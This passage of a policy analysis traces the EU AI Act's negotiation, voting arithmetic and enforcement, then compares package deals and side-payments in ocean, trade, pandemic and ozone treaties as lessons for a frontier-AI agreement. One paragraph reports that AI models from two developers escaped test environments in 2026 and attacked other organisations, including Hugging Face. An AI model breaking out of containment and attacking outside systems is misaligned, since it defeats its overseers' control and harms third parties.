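By autumn 2023 the Parliament and the Council were negotiating rules for foundation models, then the term for large general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Spain, which chaired the Council, had proposed a tiered approach with more duties for more powerful models. On 10 November several large countries, including France and Germany, asked negotiators to drop the tiered approach, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*. The Parliament's representatives walked out. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the Parliament, said in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that he would then have put the law's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%".

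Eight days later Germany, France and Italy circulated a joint paper arguing that the risks lay in how people used AI rather than in the technology, so the law should regulate uses and a code of conduct should cover the models. Developers would publish fact sheets about their models and face penalties only after repeated breaches, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Fortune (2023) pointed out that under this plan the law would have covered the ChatGPT app but not the GPT-4 model that powered it.

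France and Germany both had companies to protect. Cédric O, a cofounder of the French start-up Mistral, led its lobbying. The German government championed Aleph Alpha, which had funding from SAP and Bosch. Italy had no comparable company and was the least vocal of the three.

The Parliament was united in considering it unacceptable to exempt the most powerful models and leave the whole burden on the smaller firms that built products with them, according to the journalist Bertuzzi (2024). Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, acknowledged that leaving the models out of the text and dealing with them in later decisions might end the deadlock, but he did not want to do that.

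### Counting a blocking minority

The three governments easily represented enough people to meet the population requirement for blocking the law. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2022/2518* (2022) gives 2023 population shares of 18.59% for Germany, 15.16% for France and 13.32% for Italy, or 47.07% in total. The other 24 members had only 52.93%, well short of 65%. But because only three states were opposed, those 24 could still have passed the law.

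Any fourth state, even Malta with 0.12% of the population, would have completed the blocking minority. The table uses the 2024 population shares, which applied when governments voted, from the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2023/2827* (2023).

| States voting no | Share of population | Can they block? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 47.08% | No, one state short |
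| Germany, France, Italy, Malta | 47.20% | Yes |
| Germany, France, Italy, Austria | 49.10% | Yes |
| France, Italy, Austria, Slovakia | 31.59% | No, too few people |
| France, Italy, Austria, Poland | 38.75% | Yes |

Austria was the most likely fourth member, but it wanted stronger protection for the public rather than the lighter rules for developers that France wanted. It worried about data protection and about the exceptions that let police use intrusive technologies such as remote biometric identification.

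States with such different aims can defeat a law together by voting no, but they would find it much harder to agree on what to demand instead. France could not easily promise Austria tighter limits on the police, because the French interior ministry liked the exceptions.

### The December compromise

Negotiators met again on 6 December and reached a deal on the whole law on 8 December, after more than 36 hours of talks. They settled the rules for models first, after about 22 hours, and then spent much of the remaining time on law enforcement. The Parliament got binding rules for all general-purpose models, with heavier duties for those that pose a "systemic risk".

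Every developer must document its model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, including with simulated attacks, to reduce the risks they find, and to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Rules and proposals elsewhere have converged on a threshold ten times higher. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that such training cost tens of millions of euros and said that only a handful of companies developed models with systemic risk. A company can argue that its model is safe enough to be exempt from this classification, and the Commission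 can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as those above it.

The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. Its change takes effect unless the Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council objects, so a single government cannot block the change as it could under a treaty that required unanimous amendment.

Developers who release a model under an open-source licence and publish its weights do not have to write the technical documentation, although they still need a copyright policy and a training summary. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The exemption was useful to Mistral, which had released its first models openly.

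The three governments got part of what they had asked for:

| Subject | Joint paper of November 2023 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for models | A code of conduct instead of legal duties | Legal duties, with a code of practice as one way to meet them |
| Penalties | Only after repeated breaches | Fines, starting a year after the duties |
| Less powerful models | Same code of conduct | Mostly documentation and copyright duties |

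The code survived in a different role, as one way to comply with the law. Developers that refuse to sign are not exempt, because a developer that does not follow an approved code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying, according to EdLaw's *General-purpose AI models*, which reproduces the law.

### Trades across the rest of the law

The rules for models were one chapter of a law that also banned some uses of AI and regulated others, such as AI in hiring. Because the law was so broad, each side had something to lose if the talks failed. The Parliament won on models, while governments won several exceptions for law enforcement and kept military and national security uses out of the law. This looks like a package deal, though the two sides may never have explicitly made that trade.

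The package also caused divisions within the governments that opposed it. In Paris, the economy ministry wanted to hold out on Mistral's behalf. But the culture ministry wanted protection for copyright holders, and the interior ministry was satisfied with the law enforcement exceptions, Bertuzzi reports. A vote against the law would also have sacrificed what those two ministries had gained. As in Putnam's account of the Bonn summit, some people inside a reluctant government wanted what outsiders were asking it to accept.

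### A unanimous vote that nobody needed

The deal still needed the governments' approval. In January 2024, French officials tried to delay the vote and looked for allies to change or reject the text. Mangin reports in *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions before voting* that several delegations asked for clarification on open source and other exemptions, and that some wanted a smaller role for the AI Office.

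Belgium, which had taken over the Council's presidency, refused to make significant changes because doing so might have lost the Parliament's support. It gave governments a finished text to accept or reject and kept to a tight timetable, partly to limit lobbying. Belgium could do this because it did not need every government's vote, whereas under unanimity France could have blocked the text until it was changed.

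Germany decided the outcome. Its digital minister, Volker Wissing, had opposed the law, but the other parties in his coalition supported it, and he gave way on 30 January. France, Italy and Austria had only 30.38% of the EU's population without Germany. Adding Slovakia, which had concerns of its own, would have raised their share to only 31.59%. To block the law, they would still have needed another state at least as populous as the Netherlands, or two or more smaller ones.

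Italy then decided not to oppose the text. It held the presidency of the G7, a group of rich democracies, where AI was a major topic, and it wanted to avoid a public fight. France was the last to agree. It had obtained a promise of regular updates to the systemic-risk threshold, a reference to trade secrets in the preamble and an accompanying declaration, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. France presumably hoped that a rising threshold would spare European developers the heavier duties.

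On 2 February the ambassadors of all 27 states approved the law. Ministers did the same on 21 May, again unanimously.

By then, a French vote against the law would not have changed the outcome, and voting for it kept France on good terms with the people who would carry it out. The Commission still had to issue about 20 sets of detailed rules, and it planned to staff the AI Office partly with experts on loan from national governments. France also hoped to host part of the office. Austria and Slovakia voted for the law and put their objections in written statements.

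The final tally is therefore a poor measure of how much governments liked the law. It also doesn't show the influence of the voting rule. France settled for modest changes because the other member states could outvote it, much as the United States had reason to accept a softened text at the UN in 2025.

### From the code of practice to the first investigations

The code of practice for general-purpose models came out in July 2025, just before the duties took effect on 2 August. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties a year later. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission expects developers of the most advanced models to address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models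 itself, order corrections and fine developers.

These powers go well beyond anything in the Council of Europe's convention or the summit declarations, but the office has few people to use them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began.

The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Some concerned safety, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026).

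In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their models had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations. It planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

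The companies may have a good defence. The Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A Commission official argued that the law applies once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened when OpenAI's models attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. This broad reading could lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

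If the companies win, the EU's law will have the same gap for internal testing as the Council of Europe's convention. The EU does have courts that can settle the question.

### The changes of 2026

The EU amended the Act in 2026, mainly to reduce the burden on business. The amendments delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent.

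The amendments did not delay the duties for general-purpose models. They strengthened the AI Office somewhat by giving it sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). National authorities remain responsible for some areas, including law enforcement and banking.

The Commission proposed the changes in November 2025. The Parliament approved them in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). The Council approved them on 29 June, and they took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for high-risk systems.

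Few treaties can change that quickly, but here the speed helped those who wanted to postpone rules. If amendments had required unanimity, any government that preferred the original dates could have blocked the change, just as one permanent member of the Security Council could keep the sanctions on Iraq in place. Negotiators who want an AI agreement to get stricter over time may like majority amendment less once they consider that a later majority could loosen the rules.

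### Why a world agreement could not simply copy the EU

The EU adopted the AI Act under majority-voting rules that its members had accepted decades earlier for laws on their common market. Those rules came from treaties that every member had to ratify. Before a new frontier-AI organisation could decide by majority, each state, including the United States and China, would have to agree to give up its veto.

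Even in the EU, governments keep vetoes where they feel most vulnerable. Member states still decide foreign policy by unanimity, and the AI Act leaves national security to each of them. A worldwide agreement on frontier AI would have to deal with both subjects.

Outvoted governments also have strong reasons to comply with EU law. The Commission can take them to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them, and ignoring the law would put a valuable common market at risk. EU governments also vote together often, which Maggi and Morelli expect to make majority rule more stable. No AI body gives the United States or China similar reasons to comply.

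The home governments of the leading developers had no vote on the AI Act. The Act covers any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, so European governments were largely regulating American companies. The strongest resistance came from two governments with much smaller developers at home. A government with a company like OpenAI or Anthropic to protect would probably have resisted more.

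If the United States, with about 340 million people, had been a voting member in November 2023, it would have been the fourth state that Germany, France and Italy needed to block the law under the same voting rule. Together, the four would have represented about 70% of the enlarged EU's population.

Other governments could borrow the EU's use of market access. A group of countries with enough customers can set conditions for selling models in their markets without needing the United States or China to agree. But like Britain's planned compact, such conditions would not cover models that developers keep for internal use.

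The developers' home governments can also retaliate. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg reports that the planned investigations could increase tensions with the United States. The Commission does not need American consent to fine OpenAI or Anthropic, but it has to consider how the United States might respond.

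## Package deals in the law of the sea, trade and pandemic treaties

France accepted the AI Act partly because it also contained provisions that some French ministries wanted. Treaty negotiators also use packages to win over reluctant states, but a state they outvote can stay out of the treaty. Negotiations on the oceans, world trade and pandemics show when a package brings reluctant states in, and when it delays agreement on every issue until the hardest one is settled.

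### Bargaining over the oceans

UN conferences in 1958 and 1960 failed to settle how far a country's territorial waters extend. As Treves explains in *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*, the number of independent states doubled in the decade before 1967, and most of the new ones cared at least as much about fish and minerals as about navigation. In 1967 Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, raised the subject of the deep seabed, where metal-rich rocks lie beyond any country's jurisdiction. He wanted them to be the "common heritage of mankind". The UN General Assembly decided to deal with all these subjects at one conference, which opened in 1973.

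Governments doubted that a majority vote on such important interests would produce lasting rules, according to United Nations (2014). Under a "Gentleman's Agreement", they agreed not to vote on matters of substance until they had exhausted all efforts at consensus. Declaring those efforts exhausted required the votes of two-thirds of the states present and voting, and those votes also had to come from a majority of all the states at the session. If 150 states took part but only 100 voted, two-thirds would be 67, but the declaration would need 76 votes. An objector could therefore delay a decision for years but could not be sure of blocking it permanently.

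The main bargain was between coastal states and naval powers. Coastal states gained territorial waters of up to 12 nautical miles, where many had claimed only 3, and control of fishing, oil and other resources out to 200 miles. The wider territorial waters would have covered more than 100 straits used for international shipping, so the United States and the Soviet Union sought and won a right of "transit passage" for their fleets through such straits. Developing countries that could not afford to mine the deep seabed gained an international authority that would license mining, do its own mining and share the proceeds.

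Each state could accept articles it disliked for the sake of the rest, as state A did in the earlier numerical example. The conference protected the package by banning reservations, except where an article expressly allowed them. It also helped that not all the disputes divided rich countries from poor ones. The coastal and landlocked groups each included both.

The UN law of the sea conference began without a draft treaty. In 1975 it asked the chairmen of its three main committees to write one, and they were free to choose among the proposals or write their own articles. From 1977 the conference's officers revised the text only if a change had "widespread and substantial support". Consensus usually lets a single objector block a passage, but under this rule an objector had to win over many others to get one removed.

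### The American refusal and the 1994 rewrite

Governments had agreed on most of the text when Ronald Reagan became US president in 1981 and reopened the chapter on seabed mining. His government objected to limits on production, a duty to sell mining technology, and a review procedure through which other states could later change the rules without American consent. Many delegations did not want to reopen the bargain. Hungary's delegate rejected amendments "clearly opposed to the major components of the package deal", according to the United Nations' *173rd meeting* (1982).

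The conference then declared that it had exhausted its efforts to reach consensus, and it rejected every amendment it voted on. On 30 April 1982, at the request of the United States, it voted on the whole treaty and adopted it by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted no, as did Israel, Turkey and Venezuela, which had separate grievances over matters such as maritime boundaries. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union abstained, so the treaty lacked the support of several of the few countries able to mine the seabed.

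The United States lost little by refusing to join the convention. In 1983 Reagan claimed a 200-mile zone and announced that the United States would follow the convention's navigation rules, which he treated as customary law. Treves likewise presumes that most of the convention's rules, except those that set up institutions, reflect custom. Because the ban on reservations bound only members, the United States could still choose the parts it liked.

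The seabed chapter was different because the new authority needed the industrial countries' money and technology. The UN Secretary-General held informal consultations from 1990, and in July 1994 the General Assembly adopted an agreement that rewrote the chapter before the convention entered into force that November. The agreement removed the duty to transfer technology and the limits on production, reserved a seat on the authority's council for the United States if it joined, and let groups of states with major interests in mining block the council's decisions.

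Treves credits this agreement with making very wide membership possible, and by November 2014 the convention had 166 parties, including the EU. The United States has still not joined. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, which was enough to block ratification. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits, issued outside the UN system, for American companies to mine the international seabed.

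The concessions of 1994 therefore failed to bring in the country that had demanded them most loudly, although most other industrial countries joined. Canada was content even with the original bargain. Beesley, in *The Negotiating Strategy of UNCLOS III*, reports that the Canadian government considered the conference a "smashing success". Canada had one of the world's longest coastlines, so it gained a great deal from the 200-mile zone whatever happened to seabed mining.

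### How the Uruguay Round closed

Trade negotiators used an even stricter package, the single undertaking, in which each government must accept all the results of a negotiation or none of them. The Tokyo Round of the 1970s had produced separate codes on subjects such as subsidies, and most developing countries declined to sign most of them. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986 under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, removed that choice.

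The Uruguay Round of trade talks combined subjects on which different countries stood to gain. The United States, the European Community and Japan wanted rules on patents and on services such as banking. Many developing countries wanted an end to quotas on their textile exports, and food exporters wanted smaller farm subsidies in Europe and the United States. In December 1988 Latin American food exporters used the package to protect their demand by refusing to release the results already agreed on other subjects until there was progress on agriculture. The round nearly failed over farm subsidies in 1990, but the United States and the European Community settled their main differences in 1992, and ministers signed the results in April 1994.

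Those trades explain only part of the outcome. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg 2002) distinguishes two ways states reach consensus. In law-based bargaining, states treat one another as formal equals, so each accepts only what leaves it better off, and the gains are roughly balanced. In power-based bargaining, strong states use advantages from outside the rules, above all the size of their markets, which can leave some members worse off than before even though nobody objected. Steinberg finds that governments launched trade rounds through law-based bargaining and closed them through power-based bargaining.

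The United States and the European Community closed the Uruguay Round by threatening to leave the old GATT. They had the results written into a new treaty that created the WTO and included an updated GATT, and then withdrew from the old one. A country that refused the package could have stayed in the old agreement with any others that refused, but it would have lost its guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets.

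Suppose a developing country values its position under the old agreement at 5, the new package at 3 and a future without guaranteed access at 0. It would veto the package if doing so preserved the old agreement. But if the two largest traders are leaving the old agreement regardless, the country must choose between 3 and 0, so it joins the consensus. It ends up 2 points worse off than before, even though no one outvoted it or broke the consensus rule.

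It is harder to say how many countries were in this position. The package phased out textile quotas over ten years, and a government that wanted a more open economy may have welcomed parts of it that others resented. Still, Steinberg's account shows that a veto does not make states equal. A veto protects a country only as far as its fallback is secure, and in this case other members could change the fallback.

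### Why the Doha Round stalled

WTO members launched the Doha Round in 2001, again as a single undertaking, with farm subsidies, industrial tariffs and services in one package. It came closest to success in July 2008. Pascal Lamy, the WTO's director-general, said afterwards that positions had converged on 18 of 20 topics. The talks broke down on the nineteenth, a safeguard that would let developing countries raise tariffs when farm imports surged. India and the United States could not agree on how large a surge should trigger it. Because of the single undertaking, members could not adopt the other 18 separately. By December 2015, ministers could not agree to reaffirm the round's mandate.

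The Uruguay and Doha rounds had much the same formal rule, so the rule alone cannot explain why only Uruguay concluded. A large part of the explanation is probably what governments stood to lose by refusing. A government that rejected the Uruguay package risked losing what it already had, whereas one that rejected the Doha package kept the WTO and all its existing agreements. The United States and the EU could hardly repeat their Uruguay threat, since they would have had to abandon an organisation whose rules on patents and services they had worked hard to get. By then their markets were also a smaller share of the world economy, and China and India had more bargaining power.

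Governments that wanted more open trade could also sign agreements with individual partners, as many did during those years. This option made failure in Geneva easier to accept.

### Taking parts out of the package

Members eventually reached agreement on parts of the Doha Round by negotiating subjects separately. The round's mandate allowed early agreements to take effect before the rest was ready. In 2013 members agreed on trade facilitation, meaning simpler and faster customs procedures. Almost every country gains from such procedures, and developing countries could set their own timetables for implementing the agreement and make some obligations conditional on receiving aid.

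Even so, India used its veto in July 2014 to relink subjects that had been separated on paper. It blocked the legal text because it wanted protection for its public food stockpiles, which had no direct connection to customs forms. It gave way in November after receiving firmer assurances, and the agreement took effect in 2017.

WTO members were able to conclude the 2022 fisheries agreement because they postponed the harder dispute, over subsidies that help fleets grow too large, and banned only subsidies for illegal fishing and for fishing overfished stocks. The agreement took effect in September 2025. It will end automatically if members do not adopt broader rules within four years, unless the WTO's General Council decides otherwise. The deadline is meant to keep pressure on members to finish the negotiations. But the General Council normally works by consensus, so a member that regrets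 the agreement could end it by blocking both the broader rules and an extension.

Separate deals also leave members with less to trade in negotiations on the remaining issues. This concern is a large part of the current dispute over plurilateral agreements, which bind only the members that join them.

At the WTO's ministerial conference in Cameroon in March 2026, India alone blocked the investment facilitation agreement, after South Africa and Türkiye had dropped their objections, according to St. Martin News Network's *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation*. The agreement had 131 backers, 94 of them developing countries. It does not open markets, protect investors or let them sue governments, and much of it resembles reforms India has made at home.

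India's official reason for its veto is that the WTO is a trade body and the wrong place for investment rules. Nandi's *India backs investment facilitation objectives* reports a further explanation from the Global Trade Research Initiative, an Indian research group. It argues that large economies may stop negotiating about farm subsidies if they can get what they want through separate agreements. India still wants a permanent settlement on its food stockpiles, and its consent to other members' projects is one of the few things it can offer in exchange. On that view, India is using its veto to keep bargaining power over agriculture rather than to oppose investment rules.

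Supporters of another agreement, on e-commerce, have bypassed the veto. Sixty-six members with about 70% of world trade have begun applying it through "interim arrangements" while still trying to bring it into the WTO's rulebook, The Indian Express' *India & most WTO members remain at loggerheads on plurilateral pacts* reports. India wrote to the WTO on 9 July 2026 asking what legal basis its director-general had for acting as the agreement's depositary. Pakistan raised similar doubts. The United States and Brazil joined them that month, while Singapore and China defended the arrangements, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026).

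India's position may be softening. In September 2026 it proposed safeguards under which members might bring plurilateral agreements into the WTO, and said staying out of one should not harm a member's rights, according to The Indian Express' *India sets terms to advance talks on WTO plurilateral deal* (2026). Days earlier, the BRICS group of emerging economies, chaired by India, had issued a declaration calling for "appropriate pathways" for such agreements. According to Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026), it is unclear whether India has really moved, and this will probably remain unclear for a long time. India could use the discussion of safeguards to hold up each new agreement.

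### The pandemic treaty's missing annex

The World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement rests on an exchange between countries where a dangerous pathogen appears and countries whose companies can make vaccines from samples of it. Laboratories need the samples, or at least the pathogen's genetic sequence, as early as possible. Countries that supply the samples want a share of the resulting products, because many developing countries waited months for COVID-19 vaccines that richer countries had already bought.

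Article 12 of the treaty text published by WHO (2025) sets out the exchange. Governments would rapidly share samples and sequences. In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would aim to give WHO access to 20% of the vaccines, medicines and tests it produces, as it makes them. It would aim to donate at least 10% of its production and offer the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. WHO would distribute these products according to risk and need.

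Governments could not agree on how this would work in practice. They had already missed a deadline in May 2024, and WHO's draft from that month shows they were still negotiating on the basis that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025) reports that they settled the percentages in April 2025 and that, after a final session of more than 24 hours, the only remaining dispute was over technology transfer. Governments left the detailed terms of the exchange to an annex and adopted the treaty on 20 May 2025.

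Postponing the annex allowed the treaty to be adopted, but it is not yet in force. Governments cannot sign it until the World Health Assembly, where WHO's members meet, has adopted the annex. It then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. All parts of the exchange of samples for vaccines must also start at the same time, so supplying countries do not have to hand over samples under the new system before the promises on vaccines apply. Until the treaty is in force, the World Health Assembly's *WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2025) only urges governments to act in the treaty's spirit.

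A working group missed its May 2026 deadline for finishing the annex, and the Assembly gave it more time. The group's ninth meeting ended on 13 November 2026 with progress on both halves of the exchange but no agreed text, and the new target is May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Three more rounds are due between January and March, Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports.

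The main dispute is over when users of the samples become legally bound to give something back. According to Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, more than 80 states, mostly developing countries, proposed standard contracts in December 2025 that users would have to accept before getting access. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that full obligations from the earliest stage of research would slow scientists down and burden small companies. They also thought users would look for ways around the system.

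Both sides have since presented detailed models. Both models include a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO, binding contracts, and identifiers that let governments trace a sample and the data derived from it. The African countries' model would keep samples and raw data under the control of the countries that supply them. The EU's model would connect existing laboratories and databases, with several routes to access.

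The disagreement is hard to settle because the two halves of the exchange happen at different times. A country can send a genetic sequence in a day and cannot take it back, while vaccines arrive months later, when every government wants them for its own people. In November, Algeria, speaking for the African countries, warned against "access by design and benefit by convenience" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

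But the suppliers' bargaining power is also limited, because manufacturers can often find sequences elsewhere. Pakistan replied that being able to find data does not guarantee getting it quickly, lawfully and traceably. That is true, but a company in a hurry may use whatever data it can find.

The Assembly could adopt the annex by a two-thirds vote, and developing countries have enough votes to do so. But adoption would achieve little if the governments of the main vaccine-producing countries then stayed out. The United States, one of those countries, already withdrew from WHO in January 2026.

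Fear of disease has not yet forced a compromise either. WHO was responding to a new Ebola outbreak when the Assembly extended the talks in May 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO's pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*. Delegates at the September round told Ramakrishnan (2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*) that there was no reason to rush, given the stakes.

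### What to join, and what to postpone

The negotiations differed in four choices that drafters of a frontier-AI package would also face: which issues to combine, whether parts can take effect early, what happens to a state that stays out, and whether to settle the hardest term or postpone it.

| | Law of the sea | Uruguay Round | Doha Round | Pandemic Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues joined | Coastal zones, transit, seabed mining | Farm trade, textiles, services, patents | Farm trade, industrial tariffs, services | Pathogen samples, vaccines and medicines |
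| Could parts start early? | No | Provisionally | Yes, used from 2013 | No |
| A state that stayed out | Still benefited from the rules on zones and navigation | Would lose guaranteed access to the largest markets | Kept all existing agreements | Might still obtain genetic sequences |
| Hardest term | Settled in 1982, rewritten in 1994 | Settled | Never settled | Postponed to an annex |
| Result | In force without the United States | In force for all WTO members | Stalled, with some parts rescued | Adopted, not open for signature |

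The trade researchers have proposed most often for frontier AI is access to advanced chips and a share of AI's benefits in return for accepting safety rules. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), for instance, combines safety regulation, benefit-sharing and controls on chip exports.

Such a package will hold together better if its benefits can be withheld from outsiders, as chips and computing time can. A government could benefit from published safety research and a more stable world without joining, as the United States did with the navigation rules. Chip suppliers could also copy the end of the Uruguay Round by setting up a new body and trading freely only with its members. That would put heavy pressure on a middle power with no chip industry, but much less on the United States, which designs most of the leading chips. It might also push China to build its own supply faster.

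Such a threat also causes problems after the treaty is signed. A government that joined only because it had lost its fallback has little reason to carry out its duties with enthusiasm. This matters for rules on frontier AI, which would depend on governments reporting things that others cannot easily see.

An early agreement on incident reporting might work as the customs agreement did, since most states would gain from it and it would require little of them. But developing countries might block it even if they had no objection to reporting, because they would be giving away one of the few things they can offer in return for access to computing power. Negotiators could address this by including a modest benefit in the early agreement, such as help with setting up national testing bodies.

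Verification will probably be the hardest term to agree on, and negotiators will be tempted to leave it to an annex. If the treaty cannot take effect without the annex, a single dispute can delay everything else, as it has in the pandemic talks for a year and a half, and AI developers may release several generations of models in that time. But if the rest of the treaty takes effect immediately and permanently, states that dislike inspections will already have what they want and little reason to finish the annex.

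The fisheries agreement is a compromise between the two, because its first rules apply now but lapse if members do not complete the rest. Drafters of an AI agreement should let a large majority extend the first rules, so that no single state can end them by waiting. The provisions that lapse should also include something the reluctant states value, such as access to chips, because those states could otherwise escape the safety rules by delaying until they expire.

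## Side-payments, from the ozone fund to sharing AI's benefits

Governments used side-payments to win over reluctant states under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Some researchers want to share AI's benefits in a similar way, to persuade states to accept limits on frontier models.

### How the ozone treaty won over China and India

The original protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs, which manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year could delay each step by ten years.

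Members also had to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. UNEP's *Annex II* (1990) required them to stop importing the main chemicals from non-members in 1990 and exporting them to non-members in 1993. Bans on products containing the chemicals were to follow. A non-member could avoid these limits by obeying the controls and reporting its data.

China and India at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol. According to Pfluger's *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2010), they used only a small fraction of the world's ozone-depleting chemicals in the late 1980s, but they had about 35% of the world's people and rapidly growing demand. Forecasts implied that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could double the 1986 level of CFC production even if all four kept to the protocol. China and India were therefore pivotal because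 of what they might produce later. Both argued that the industrial countries, which used 88% of CFCs, had caused the problem and should pay to solve it.

In June 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol met in London, agreed to eliminate CFCs in industrial countries by 2000, and created the Multilateral Fund. UNEP's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) gives its budget as $160 million for 1991 to 1993, with up to $80 million more "when more countries become Parties". The United States would pay 25%, or $40 million of the first $160 million. Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. The fund would cover developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra costs of switching to other chemicals, such as the cost of converting a factory. The terms did not promise China or India a fixed share.

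India also wanted technology, because it feared depending on foreign companies for substitutes it could not make. The industrial countries promised only to take "every practicable step" to transfer technology on "fair and most favourable conditions". But the amended protocol states that developing countries' ability to comply will "depend upon" the money and technology. A country that could not comply for lack of help could say so, and the others could not then start proceedings against it before their next meeting.

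In London, the delegates from China and India promised only to recommend joining the Montreal Protocol. India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, made that promise after days of sometimes heated talks about technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990). Both countries later ratified. By the next annual meeting the protocol had 71 parties, and the newcomers included 13 developing countries, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*.

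### Majorities in both groups

Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without negotiating a new treaty. They must first try to reach consensus, but as a last resort two-thirds of those present and voting can decide, according to the protocol text reproduced by METI, Japan's economy ministry. The decision normally takes effect after six months and binds every member, including those that voted against it, as the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* records. By contrast, the London Amendment, which added new chemicals, bound only the countries that ratified it.

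Under the 1987 rule, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals, which gave the industrial countries a collective veto. In London the members kept the two-thirds threshold but replaced the consumption condition with a requirement for majorities of both the developing countries voting and the other countries voting. If 100 developing countries and 40 others vote, a proposal needs 94 votes, including at least 51 from developing countries and 21 from the others. It would fail with 120 votes if only 20 came from the others.

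This rule made joining safer for China and India because the industrial countries could no longer tighten the limits against the wishes of most developing countries, though neither China nor India gained a veto of its own. The fund uses the same rule, and its executive committee has seven members from each group. According to CETESB (2014), the environmental agency of São Paulo state, the committee had always decided by consensus, without a vote.

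A frontier-AI agreement could require separate majorities among the states that build the most capable models and among those that do not. If the first group contained only the United States and China, each would have a veto, because a majority of two requires both.

### What the money achieved

Pfluger concludes that China and India joined mainly because of the payments and partly because of the threat of trade limits. The two effects are hard to separate because every developing country faced both, but Chinese industry offers some evidence. Companies that exported refrigerators had to stop using CFCs to keep their foreign customers, whatever the fund offered. Foam makers sold mostly within China, so trade limits gave them little reason to change, and they switched because of the fund's money.

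The timing also suggests that trade limits alone were not enough. The 1987 protocol already included them, yet China and India stayed out until other countries offered money. But the first import bans began only in January 1990. As Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* notes, they would have hurt more over time, because the market open to non-members shrank as countries joined. Without the trade limits, China and India might have held out for much more money.

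The money also built support for the agreement inside the Chinese government. China's environmental agency expected to gain authority and training by administering the fund's projects, so it pressed for ratification. As in Putnam's account of the Bonn summit, foreign governments had more success because some domestic officials already wanted the same policy. India's environment ministry, by contrast, saw the phase-out as costly and unpopular. Two-thirds of the country's users of the chemicals were in small or informal businesses that the government hardly knew how to find.

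Substitutes, which chemical companies were already developing, made the bargain affordable. Many industrial countries told the London meeting that they were ahead of schedule. The Multilateral Fund's listed budgets for 1991 to 2026 total about $6.2 billion. Chatham House cites an estimate that large cloud companies will invest about 85 times that amount in 2026 alone.

A refrigerator works about as well without CFCs, but a government that gives up building frontier models has no equally good substitute of its own. The closest substitute is access to someone else's model.

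### What states could share

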